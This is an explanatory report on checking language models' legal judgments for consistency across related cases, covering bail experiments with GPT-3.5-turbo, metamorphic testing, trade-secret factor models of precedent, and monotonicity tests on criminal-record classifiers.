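# Checking Language Models' Legal Judgments for Consistency Across Related Cases

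## Why legal judgments are hard to mark and how related cases help

Someone asks a language model whether a defendant should go free on bail before trial, and the model answers no. They then make the defendant's criminal record worse, change nothing else and ask again. The model no longer answers no.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found pairs of answers like this in a small share of the cases they put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A reader with no opinion on whether the defendant deserved bail can still see that the two answers cannot both be right. A consistency check compares a model's answers to two or more related cases with a rule about how those answers must fit together. A set of answers that breaks the rule is called a violation, and at least one answer in the set must be wrong. The method is useful where the ground truth, the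 correct answer against which an examiner would mark a judgment, is unknown, as it often is in law.

Language models already assist in adjudication, mostly without making the decision itself. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of US federal judges. Of the 500 judges who received the questions, 112 replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Over 60% had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, most often for legal research. Nearly four in five did not reply, so the shares among all federal judges could be quite different. Three judges told the Washington Post's Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, that they first decide a case and then sometimes have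 a tool draft the ruling. The Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a year-long pilot of one such tool in March 2026, for certain civil motions only. Arbitration, in which the parties take their dispute to a private decision maker, has gone further. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system drafts a recommended award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary and issues the final award, as the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains. Both sides must opt in, and the association reports having trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*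 (2026). A Canadian decision has set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such overreliance in a text with no invented citations or other glaring faults.

### Where the correct answer goes missing

A legal decision can prevent the outcome that would show whether it was right. If a judge or a model refuses bail because it predicts that the suspect would commit another crime, the suspect goes to jail, and nobody learns what he would have done if released. Fluri and colleagues give this as their first reason why legal decisions are hard to check. When a court wrongly releases someone, a new arrest may reveal the mistake, but a wrongful detention leaves no such evidence. Past records therefore contain outcomes for the defendants whom judges thought safe enough to release, and a model's high score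 on those defendants is little evidence of how well it judges the rest.

In other disputes, no later event will show who was right. Courts can disagree about who should win a contract case even when all the facts are known. An appeal court may reverse a trial court on the same record, a higher court may reverse the appeal court, and some of the judges may dissent at either stage. The labels in datasets of past cases record what the last court held. Fluri and colleagues trained a small classifier on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, all of which national courts had heard first, and it matched the labels in about 82% of test cases. This figure is the classifier's rate of agreement with one court, and it measures accuracy only if that court's decisions are assumed to be correct.

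Legislatures and courts also write much of the law as open standards, such as reasonable care, undue hardship and the best interests of the child. Two careful judges can apply such a standard to the same facts and reach different decisions without either misreading the law or the facts. People also disagree about what a fair decision would be, a problem Fluri and colleagues single out. These disagreements help explain why claims that machine learning beats humans at legal decisions are still disputed, since the two sides have no agreed set of correct answers.

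### The rule in exact form

Fluri and colleagues put the bail intuition into a general form. Let $f$ be the model, $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the cases and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ their true answers, which nobody knows. $P$ is a relation among cases and $Q$ a relation among answers, and a person must be able to verify both. The starting point is a claim about the truth: whenever $P$ holds of the cases, $Q$ holds of their true answers. The model is consistent with respect to $P$ and $Q$ if its own answers behave the same way, whichever cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ an examiner picks:

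$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

A failure proves that the model made an error. When $P$ holds, the true answers satisfy $Q$. So if the model's answers break $Q$, at least one of them must be wrong, though we can't tell from this which one.

The first example is an invariance rule, which requires the answer to stay the same when nothing legally relevant has changed. Let $x_2$ be a copy of $x_1$ with one fact reworded but its meaning kept. Then $P(x_1, x_2)$ means "these two texts describe the same case", $Q(y_1, y_2)$ means $y_1 = y_2$, and the test is whether $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. Either there is a human rights violation in both texts or there is none in either, so if the model finds one in only one text, exactly one of its answers is wrong.

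The bail rule is a case of monotonicity, the requirement that making a case stronger for one side never make the outcome worse for that side. Write 1 for release and 0 for refusal. $P(x_1, x_2)$ now reads "the defendants are alike except that the second has the worse record", and $Q(y_1, y_2)$ reads $y_2 \le y_1$. Of the four possible pairs of answers only one breaks this: refusal for the lighter record and release for the heavier. Here the count of errors is open. If the court ought to refuse both defendants, the model erred on the second; if it ought to release both, on the first; and if it ought to release the first and refuse the second, the model got both wrong. (Lawyers apply the same pattern to decided cases, where it goes by the name of the a fortiori constraint.)

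Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists but is unknown. That seems safe enough for a prediction of reoffending, but less so for an open standard, because a lawyer may well hold that the judge could properly have either granted or refused release. A weaker form of the check still works. If every pair of decisions that a reasonable judge could defend satisfies $Q$, then no reasonable judge could defend a pair that breaks $Q$, even though each decision might be defensible on its own. The examiner can then claim that nobody should issue the two decisions together, but not that a particular one is false.

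The formula also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same case. Language models can answer an identical question differently on different occasions (instability), so a violation may come from chance alone. One of the answers is still wrong, but the error may be unrelated to the fact the examiner altered.

### Testing a program whose right output nobody knows

Software engineers met this problem decades earlier. Conventional testing assumes a test oracle, a means of telling whether a program's output is right, but the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker had pointed out that in practice there often is none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without one. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links all run both ways. In a large network, a tester can easily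 check that each step follows a real link but cannot confirm that the path is the shortest. However, the shortest distance from $a$ to $c$ must equal the shortest distance from $c$ to $a$. In their worked case, a faulty program gives a distance of 34 from $c$ to $a$, by way of $b$. The tester can find the fault without knowing the right distance by running the trip backwards and running its two legs separately to see whether they add up to 34.

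They called the method metamorphic testing because new test cases evolve out of old ones. The old ones were mainly tests that the program had passed, which engineers tended to set aside as uninformative. Another of their examples shows how such tests can help reveal faults. A program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly reports that it is sixth. When asked for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, it finds neither, because it skips an entry each time it moves to the upper half of a list. It found 25 partly by luck. Likewise, even if everyone agreed that one of a model's verdicts was correct, that would be little evidence of how the model would treat a closely related case.

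Metamorphic testing has since spread to language models. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review 93 studies that combine the two. They describe the missing-oracle problem as particularly severe for language models, since many tasks allow several acceptable outputs and the same prompt may produce different ones. They define a metamorphic relation generally, as a relation over inputs and outputs together that must hold if the system is correct. The formula with $P$ and $Q$ is one way of writing such a relation, and Fluri and colleagues present their own work as an instance of metamorphic testing. They add a focus on questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge rather than just hard to obtain.

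Zheng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative, which should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. But on a scale of one to five stars, the two sentences should get different ratings, and a tester who required equal ratings would be reporting a false fault. So whether a rule holds depends on how finely the system answers. For example, one more minor offence might rightly leave a decision to grant bail unchanged but raise the sum the court demands.

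### Real errors and missed errors

A check is sound if every violation it finds is a real error, and complete if it finds every real error. Fluri and colleagues favour soundness: they keep mainly to rules that should hold without exception and accept that they will find fewer bugs. This seems the right choice when there is no answer key, because someone then has to decide by argument whether each doubtful violation is a real error. An examiner with a key could try doubtful rules and look up the answers to separate real errors from false alarms (apparent violations caused by a faulty rule or a faulty altered case). Under a sound rule, a single counterexample shows that the model is inconsistent. Proving that a model is consistent on every possible input is computationally hard for most properties.

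Finding no violations is only weak evidence that a model judges well. A model that refuses bail to everyone never breaks the bail rule, and a model that misreads a case in the same way in both wordings never breaks the rewording rule. The number of violations found also depends on how hard the tester looks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, by rotating or mirroring positions without pawns in ways that cannot affect who is winning. The engine's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of randomly chosen positions. When they used a genetic algorithm to search for positions with larger changes, the figure was between 0.08% and 0.2% over three runs. These failures are still rare, but a tester who had stopped at random sampling would have judged the same engine to be more consistent.

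Passing one consistency check is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. In the same work, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast future events, and the probabilities they gave to an event and its opposite should have summed to one. GPT-3.5-turbo made large errors on 52.6% of questions and GPT-4 on 10.9%. On a harder check, which related four probabilities through Bayes' rule, the figures were 68.6% and 58.8%. Fluri and colleagues then prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Its rate of large errors fell to 2.9% on the first check, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the rewording check and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the Bayes' rule check. The Bayes' rule figures come from 51 sets of questions, so that last rise amounts to five sets, and Fluri and colleagues claim only a small bit of evidence that improvement on one check need not carry over to the others. Both models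 are long out of date, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones, but the concern about training a model on whichever checks are available does not depend on those figures.

Soundness is harder to ensure than it looks from the formula, because someone has to produce cases for which $P$ really holds. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo reword the human rights cases, then checked by hand that the meaning was preserved. This can be a fine judgment. In the sample they print with their prompt, the original mentions an applicant who inherited shares of "several plots of land in another village", while one rewording has "numerous land plots" and another has "a few different plots of land in another town". These differences probably wouldn't affect a human rights claim, though they could conceivably affect a claim about the applicant's means. Fluri and colleagues concede that they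 may have missed some unsound rewordings.

Soundness also requires that $P$ guarantees $Q$, and whether it does depends on the question asked. Earlier researchers had used similar descriptions of defendants to ask whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because they could not be certain that each additional crime on a record raises the true chance of reoffending. It is unlikely but possible that the chance falls past some point. By contrast, they call it "definitely unfair and illogical" to grant bail to the defendant with the worse record and refuse it to the other. They also tried the reoffending question and saw similar inconsistencies.

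That rule is a claim about law and fairness, so people can dispute it, unlike the symmetry of a chessboard. A court deciding on bail usually cares whether the defendant will come back for trial. A defendant who has an additional old conviction but attended every hearing in that case has given the court a reason for trust that a defendant with a shorter record may lack. The prompts contained only the charge, the numbers of earlier offences, and the defendant's age and sex, not attendance at past hearings, so the rule looks safe for these cases. It would need to be stated more carefully if the model were given a full case file.

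## What legal principles imply about pairs of cases

The bail rule assumes that, under the law, a worse criminal record never helps a defendant. To write more rules like it, a tester has to know which facts help which side. The best-known principle of legal consistency, "treat like cases alike," doesn't identify those facts. It requires the same outcome in two cases that are alike, but any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. Suppose two companies each sue a former employee for taking a secret recipe. Only one of the employees had signed a confidentiality agreement, and they left in different months. A judge who lets one company win and the other lose can always reply, correctly, that the cases were different.

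An old objection to the principle that like cases should be treated alike is that it is empty until the law specifies which similarities matter. The objection seems correct about the bare principle, so a tester needs a list of material facts, the facts that the governing law treats as bearing on the outcome. Under the invariance rule, two cases that differ only in a fact that is not on the list, such as the month, must come out the same way. If the law also settles which side a fact favours, a second rule, monotonicity, applies. For example, a signed agreement strengthens a company's claim, so if a company without one wins, a company with one must win too, provided nothing else differs.

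### Facts that favour one side

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have worked on such lists most of all for US trade-secret disputes, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential business information. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) traces the work back to HYPO, a program by Rissland and Ashley that built arguments out of earlier cases. HYPO described a dispute along 13 dimensions, which are aspects of a case that can favour a side to varying degrees. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. Typically only four or five dimensions applied to a given case.

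HYPO's successor CATO, by Ashley and Aleven, used factors instead. A factor is a recurring type of fact that favours one side, and in CATO it is either present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all 26 factors, 13 for each side. One factor favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, and another does if the defendant agreed not to disclose the information. Factors that favour the defendant include that competitors already knew the information, or that they could work it out by taking the product apart (reverse engineering).

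CATO's designers based these directions on what judges had written. Judges had said that a plaintiff's failure to take any security measures positively helped the defendant, so the designers made that failure a factor for the defendant. They found no judge who had said that keeping the secret from all outsiders positively helped the plaintiff, so they did not make that a factor for the plaintiff. When someone edits a case for a test, deleting a sentence about the plaintiff's security measures therefore removes a factor for the plaintiff, whereas writing that the plaintiff took no measures also adds one for the defendant.

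A list like this answers the emptiness objection with evidence about what courts treat as relevant, but it includes only the factors found in the cases its compilers read. CATO's designers analysed considerably more cases than HYPO's and identified 12 factors that HYPO's dimensions had not covered. Reading more cases would probably reveal further factors.

Neither program picked a winner. CATO generated an argument citing a precedent for one side, a response distinguishing that precedent by a relevant difference, and a rebuttal. If the precedent was decided for the plaintiff, the defendant can distinguish it only by pointing to a factor in the precedent that favored the plaintiff and is missing from the new case, or a factor in the new case that favors the defendant and was missing from the precedent. Any other difference in factors makes the new case stronger for the plaintiff.

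### What one precedent settles

The philosopher John Horty turned this pattern of argument into exact definitions of when a precedent forces a later decision. Write $F^{\pi}$ for the plaintiff factors in a case $F$ and $F^{\delta}$ for its defendant factors. A new case $G$ is at least as strong for the plaintiff as $F$ if

$$F^{\pi} \subseteq G^{\pi} \quad \text{and} \quad G^{\delta} \subseteq F^{\delta}.$$

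A case $G$ is at least as strong for the plaintiff as a case $F$ if $G$ has every plaintiff factor that $F$ has and no defendant factor that $F$ lacks. Under the result model, a plaintiff who won $F$ must also win every such $G$, and the same holds for defendants with the roles exchanged. This is the a fortiori constraint. It fits the general form of a consistency check, with "$G$ is at least as strong as $F$" as the relation between the cases. If $f$ gives the answer for each case, and 1 stands for a plaintiff's win, the relation between the answers is $f(F) \le f(G)$.

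As a small example, consider six factors from CATO's list. Three favor the plaintiff: the defendant deceived the plaintiff (P1), the plaintiff took security measures (P2), and the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information (P3). Three favor the defendant: the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders (D1), the product can be reverse-engineered (D2), and the information is obtainable elsewhere (D3). Each factor is present or absent, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible cases. Suppose a court has found for the plaintiff in the case where only P1, P2, D1 and D2 are present.

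A later case must have the same outcome as the precedent if it contains P1 and P2 and does not contain D3. P3, D1 and D2 may each be present or absent, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ cases. One of the eight is the precedent itself, and "treat like cases alike" would settle only that one. The outcomes of the other seven follow from knowing which side each factor favours.

Suppose a language model that accepts this precedent finds for the defendant in a case with P1, P2, P3 and D1. This answer is a violation, because the plaintiff's case is stronger than in the precedent: there is now a confidentiality agreement, and reverse engineering is no longer a problem. But if the new case has P1, P2, P3 and D3, the language model can find for the defendant without a violation. The plaintiff's position has improved in three ways, but the information is now obtainable elsewhere, which the earlier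 court did not have to weigh. The result model does not determine whether D3 is important enough to change the outcome.

If the model does find for the defendant there, that answer settles many more cases than the precedent did. It means that D3 alone outweighs all three plaintiff factors together, so the defendant must win every case that contains D3, which is 32 of the 64. In general, a decision settles more cases when the winner's position was weaker. A tester who wants many checks from few questions should therefore begin with cases that look lopsided and see whether the model ever finds for the weaker side.

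A real precedent and a model's earlier answer have different roles in such a test. In the common law, which courts build up from their own decisions, later courts must follow a precedent even if the earlier court decided it wrongly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. Because of this duty, called stare decisis, a model's answer is wrong in law if it conflicts with a binding precedent. A model's earlier answer has no such authority. If it was a mistake, the model doesn't have to repeat it in a stronger case, and the right remedy may be to correct the earlier answer.

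### Reasons as well as results

Courts usually explain their decisions, but the result model doesn't use the explanation, so it allows for the possibility that the winner needed every factor in their favour. Horty's other definition, the reason model, uses the court's stated reason, which may include only some of those factors. If the court in the example wrote that the plaintiff won because of the deception, then P1 alone outweighs D1 and D2 together. The plaintiff must then win any case with P1 and without D3, whichever of the other four factors are present. This covers 16 cases, twice as many as under the result model.

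| Later case | Result model | Reason model, with P1 as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, D1 | plaintiff must win | plaintiff must win |
| P1, D1, D2 | open | plaintiff must win |
| P1, P2, P3, D3 | open | open |
| P2, P3, D1 | open | open |

The same idea yields a definition of consistency for a whole set of cases. Each decision ranks the winner's reason above all the loser's factors in that case, and so above any selection of them. A set is inconsistent if one decision ranks some group of plaintiff factors above some group of defendant factors and another decision ranks the same two groups the other way round. Let $R_F$ be the reason for a plaintiff's win in $F$ and $R_G$ the reason for a defendant's win in $G$. Working through the definition, the two decisions clash exactly when

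$$R_F \subseteq G^{\pi} \quad \text{and} \quad R_G \subseteq F^{\delta},$$

or in words, when the reason that won each case was also present in the other. The result model is the special case in which each reason consists of all the winner's factors.

This also exposes faulty reasoning in cases where the outcome is permissible. If the later case has factors P1, P2, D1 and D3, the defendant may win because D3 is new. But if the opinion gives D1, the disclosure to outsiders, as the only reason, it treats D1 as outweighing P1. That conflicts with the precedent, which ranked P1 above D1 and D2 combined. The court could have reached the same result without conflict by relying on D3.

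Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a set of decisions is consistent under this definition exactly when some two-way monotone classifier fits all of them. Such a classifier decides every combination of factors for the plaintiff, for the defendant or for neither. Its verdict for one side never changes when that side gains a factor or the other side loses one. So a model whose answers contain no violation has behaved like some monotone decision rule on the cases tested, but it may be using another rule that differs on untested cases.

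A clash always involves two decisions with opposite outcomes, so checking for clashes takes little computation. A hundred answers contain at most 2,500 such pairs, and a program can check them all once somebody has listed the factors in each case.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe an earlier formulation that rules out any decision that would complete a cycle of preferences, which can involve more than two cases. Suppose that P1 beats D1 in one case, D1 beats P2 in another, P2 beats D2 in a third and D2 beats P1 in a fourth. No two of these decisions clash under Horty's definition, but if every factor had a fixed weight, P1 would have to outweigh itself. Testing for such cycles catches more than testing pairs does, but it assumes that factors have fixed weights, which may not be true in law. For example, deception might matter a great deal when the defendant argues that the plaintiff talked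 to outsiders, but hardly at all when anyone could learn the secret by taking the product apart. The pairwise test doesn't need this assumption, so its violations are harder to dismiss.

The reason model has a more practical weakness when the "court" is a language model. Its eight additional cases, those with P1 but without P2, depend entirely on the explanation being true. Suppose a model finds for the plaintiff in the original case and names deception as the reason. The tester then removes the security measures, and the model finds for the defendant. The reason model counts this as a violation. But the security measures may have mattered to the first verdict even though the explanation left them out. In that case, the two verdicts are compatible and the explanation is wrong. The tester can therefore report that the model's explanation does not fit its verdicts, but not that one of the verdicts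 must be mistaken. The mismatch is still a real fault in a tool that drafts reasons for judges.

A judge's published reason has legal effect whether or not it was what moved the judge. But readers can disagree about what the reason was, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson acknowledge. One example is *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. In their whole-case analysis, Bench-Capon and Atkinson attribute Mason's win to the uniqueness of the product and the defendant's knowledge that the recipe was confidential. Elsewhere, Bench-Capon points out that the court does not mention uniqueness when it discusses trade secrecy, and he concludes that Mason's security measures were enough on their own to outweigh the ease of copying the drink. Each reading settles a different set of later cases. When an opinion gives several reasons, each sufficient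 by itself, Bench-Capon and Atkinson would record them all.

The result model therefore seems better for testing a language model's verdicts, even though it applies to fewer cases. The reason model is still useful as a separate check on explanations.

### One precedent among 67 million descriptions

The example with six factors overstates the share of cases that a precedent settles. With CATO's 26 factors, there are $2^{26}$, or 67,108,864, possible descriptions of a case. A precedent with two factors on each side settles 8,192 of them under the result model, about 0.01%. The reason model, with one factor as the reason, settles twice as many, which still leaves almost all of them open. Most of these descriptions are unrealistic, since few real disputes involve 15 or 20 factors. Of the 83,682 descriptions with at most five factors, the precedent settles 378 under the result model, less than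 0.5%. Bench-Capon and Atkinson conclude that a precedent will rarely match a new case closely enough to settle it under that model.

Under the result model, a decision in one case settles only a few others. This is a serious problem for a court, which has to decide whatever cases people bring, but less so for someone testing a language model, who can ask about one case and then write a second that the first answer settles. Such tests are limited, however, because hard disputes tend to combine factors in new ways, and the result model usually doesn't determine a verdict for those.

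Bench-Capon and Atkinson propose to get more out of precedents by applying them to one issue at a time. A plaintiff in a trade-secret case has to establish several things, and these combine by strict logic:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{plaintiff wins} &\iff \text{trade secret} \land \text{misappropriated} \\
\text{trade secret} &\iff \text{valuable} \land \text{kept secret} \\
\text{misappropriated} &\iff \text{improper means} \lor (\text{used} \land \text{confidential relationship})
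\end{aligned}$$

Each lowest-level issue in this structure has only five to seven factors of its own, so a precedent on whether a company kept its information secret can govern that question in a new case even if the two disputes have little else in common.

They illustrate the gain with Boeing's suit against Sierracin, a supplier that kept making cockpit windows from Boeing's drawings after their contracts had ended. Boeing had disclosed the information to outsiders under restrictions, and to Sierracin in negotiations, but Sierracin knew it was confidential. *Televation* had held that restrictions make up for disclosure to outsiders, and *National Instruments* had held that a defendant's knowledge of confidentiality makes up for disclosure in negotiations. Even under the reason model, neither precedent applies to Boeing's case as a whole. The reason in *Televation* also included a unique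 product, which Boeing's case lacks in their analysis, and *National Instruments* involved no disclosure to outsiders. If each precedent governs only its own issue, both apply and Boeing wins.

Brüninghaus and Ashley had earlier built a program that predicted outcomes issue by issue. It gave a prediction, whether right or wrong, in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a system that compared whole cases. Bench-Capon estimates that, with a finer division into issues, no issue would need more than 32 precedents to resolve it completely. Fewer than 150 would resolve all of trade-secret law, even under the result model, down from 67 million. He calculated these numbers from the structure of the law, and nobody has assembled the 150 cases.

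Dividing a case into issues also lets a tester check consistency within that single case. The tester can ask the model separately whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff kept it secret and whether the defendant misappropriated it, and then ask who should win. If the model answers that the information was not a trade secret but still finds for the plaintiff, its answers contradict each other.

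Researchers disagree about how much the layers between facts and outcome should affect what a precedent binds. Canavotto and Horty showed that a precedent can settle a case in a layered structure but leave it open when only the basic factors are compared, and vice versa. Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, responds that the intermediate layers should help explain decisions but not constrain them. He has also objected that layered models ignore how strongly the basic facts establish an intermediate point. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that some of his examples concern matters of degree, and that a version of the layered model built for degrees avoids the criticism. A tester can avoid the dispute by using only pairs of cases for which the layered and unlayered comparisons agree.

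Matters of degree are generally hard to represent as factors. Under the traditional US statement of trade-secret law, courts should consider the extent of the plaintiff's precautions and the extent to which outsiders know the information. CATO's factors record each of these only as present or absent. Two cases can therefore have identical factors even if one plaintiff showed the drawings to three customers and the other to three hundred. If a language model decides them differently, this counts as a violation under the result model, though a lawyer might find the difference reasonable. The result model can also miss a violation. CATO has one factor for disclosure to outsiders and another, stronger one for disclosure in a public forum. If a defendant wins because the plaintiff told some outsiders, a plaintiff who disclosed the information in a public forum should lose even more clearly. But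 the second case has a different factor, so the precedent no longer matches. Bench-Capon and Atkinson fix this by recording the weaker factor whenever the stronger one is present. To avoid false alarms like the one in the drawings example, a tester has to keep the degree of every shared fact the same in both texts.

### Courts, dates and conflicting precedents

The definitions so far treat all decisions as if one court had issued them under one unchanging law. They leave out differences in date and jurisdiction, which matter in the cases that Bench-Capon and Atkinson ordered for illustration. An Illinois appeal court decided *Televation* in 1988, and a Washington court decided Boeing's case in 1987. *Televation* could not have bound the Washington court, since it came later and from another state.

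In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) add courts and dates to the comparison of facts. A precedent binds a court only if it was issued earlier and by a court with authority over the one now deciding. Their example follows the civil courts of England and Wales, where the Court of Appeal binds itself and the High Court below it, while the roughly 170 County Courts do not bind any court. They treat two decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous because the judges in one case could not yet have read the other decision.

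A precedent can also lose its force. A court with the power to do so may overrule it by deciding a relevantly similar case the other way. A decision also does not bind if it was made *per incuriam*, meaning that the court was unaware of a precedent that bound it. Deciding which courts bind which also requires judgment. The UK Supreme Court treats its own decisions as binding but may depart from them when that seems right. In this paper, Di Florio and colleagues describe the court as bound by its own decisions, but in a later one they describe it as not bound.

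Real precedents sometimes conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with two decided cases. In both, the plaintiff took security measures and the product could be reverse-engineered. In the first, the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders but still won. In the second, the plaintiff had not disclosed the secret and the defendant had deceived the plaintiff, but the defendant won. The losing plaintiff had the stronger case, so the two decisions are inconsistent. A new case that combines all four facts is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first case and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the result model requires both outcomes.

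Comparing the facts more carefully would not resolve a conflict between precedents that are all relevant. Under a common-law principle, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. In one example, the High Court faces six earlier decisions, all relevant on their facts but not all for the same side. It can discard two because they came from County Courts, and a third because the Supreme Court, which decided it, later decided a relevantly similar case the other way. Only then does the High Court need to ask which of the remaining precedents to follow. A tester who compared a model's answer with one of the discarded decisions might report a violation even though the model had the law right.

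New legislation can have the same effect as overruling, so a model may depart from an old case because of a recent statute. Bench-Capon says that predictions based on old decisions become unreliable partly because the law keeps changing. A lawyer therefore needs to confirm that each real precedent used in a check still binds the court in question.

Comparing a model's answers with each other avoids most of this work if both prompts specify the same court, date and law. Neither answer then comes from a higher court or overrules the other. If the prompts don't say where the dispute arose, the model may assume Alabama for one and Illinois for the other, and the verdicts could differ without either being wrong.

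## Tests on criminal records and tax returns

A lawyer has to read the facts of two trade-secret cases to decide which is stronger. Comparing cases is much easier when each consists of a few fields on a form. If two defendants have the same age, sex and charge, but one has three earlier convictions and the other has five, the second clearly has the worse record. Researchers have therefore tried consistency checks on criminal records and tax returns, where the ranking can be close to exact.

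*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) tested two small classifiers on criminal records. The records come from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) recounts, Dressel and Farid showed in 2018 that COMPAS, with an accuracy of roughly 65%, did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula using two facts about each defendant matched its accuracy.

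A tester can check some rules with one run of a model. For example, to check that a bank's model refuses loans to people with no income, the tester enters such a person and looks at the answer. Christakis and colleagues wanted to test rules that need more than one run. If the model refuses someone a loan, it should refuse again after the person's income falls, and checking this takes two runs. A rule that takes $k$ runs to check is a $k$-safety property, so this rule and the bail rule are both 2-safety properties.

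They wrote a small language, Nomos, in which a tester specifies a condition on the inputs ($P$ in the general formula), some code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs ($Q$). For example, the felony rule takes a defendant from the data, adds between one and ten felonies, and discards the pair if the altered defendant has more than 20. The model must rate the altered defendant's risk (low, medium or high) at least as high as the original's.

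Their twelve rules covered six fields, with one rule for raising each field and one for lowering it. They ran 5,000 pairs per rule through a neural network with 74% accuracy and a decision tree with 72%, and repeated the tests with ten random seeds. The network broke seven of the rules and the tree broke six. The table gives the average number of distinct failing pairs.

| Field | Network, moved up | Network, moved down | Tree, moved up | Tree, moved down |
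|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior offences | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Reoffended before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reoffended violently before | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The two classifiers were about equally accurate on labelled cases, but the network had 960 consistency failures and the other had 295, so accuracy was a poor guide to consistency here.

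Raising a field's value and lowering it test the same rule, because in both cases a violation is a pair in which the defendant with the longer record gets the lower risk level. The network failed on about 620 pairs when Christakis and colleagues added misdemeanours to real records, but on only four when they removed some. This is probably because most real records contain few misdemeanours, so adding several produces defendants unlike any in the training data, while removing one or two doesn't. A tester who had only shortened records would have thought the network almost perfectly consistent on this field.

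The designer of a small classifier can also rule out such failures in advance. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes risk models built to be monotonic, so that progress in rehabilitation lowers a person's score. Researchers can search many equally accurate models for ones that meet such constraints, but those models may still disagree about the same person. Language models that read a written description have no such guarantee and need to be tested.

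### The bail experiment

The failing pairs above are errors only if a longer record really means a higher risk. Fluri and colleagues were unsure of this, so they asked about bail instead of reoffending, and a later result supports their caution. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes data on sentenced defendants in which earlier arrests and convictions did not predict reoffending, although other studies have found that they do. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge who was most likely to reoffend, it relied on the defendants' records more than on anything else. On those data, a model could have passed every monotonicity check on criminal history while relying on facts that didn't predict the outcome.

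For the bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 suspects from the ProPublica data and made ten counterfactual copies of each case, five with a more severe record and five with a less severe one. For each copy, they randomly picked one or two of four facts to change: the current charge and the numbers of earlier crimes, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. They changed the chosen facts in the same direction, by adding or removing offences or by switching the charge between a felony and a misdemeanour. Age and sex stayed the same.

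The prompt described GPT-3.5-turbo as "an expert legal assistant for a judge". It instructed the model to reason only from the information provided, consider several factors first and finish with YES or NO. A short description then gave the defendant's sex and age, the charge and its class, and the three counts of earlier offences. The question was "Do you think this person should be released on bail?" Each suspect required 11 queries, one for the original description and one for each of ten copies, making 17,160 for the whole set. Fluri and colleagues report results at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. They counted a suspect as inconsistent if the answer changed in the wrong direction for any of the ten copies.

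| Temperature | Inconsistent suspects | YES became NO on a better record | NO became YES on a worse record | An undecided answer involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 (5.00%) | 7 | 3 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 21 (1.35%) | 1 | 1 | 19 |

Despite its instructions, the model sometimes answered neither YES nor NO and left the decision to the judge. Fluri and colleagues ranked these answers between YES and NO. The model's answers about a suspect therefore counted as inconsistent if it refused bail on the original record but gave an undecided answer on a worse one.

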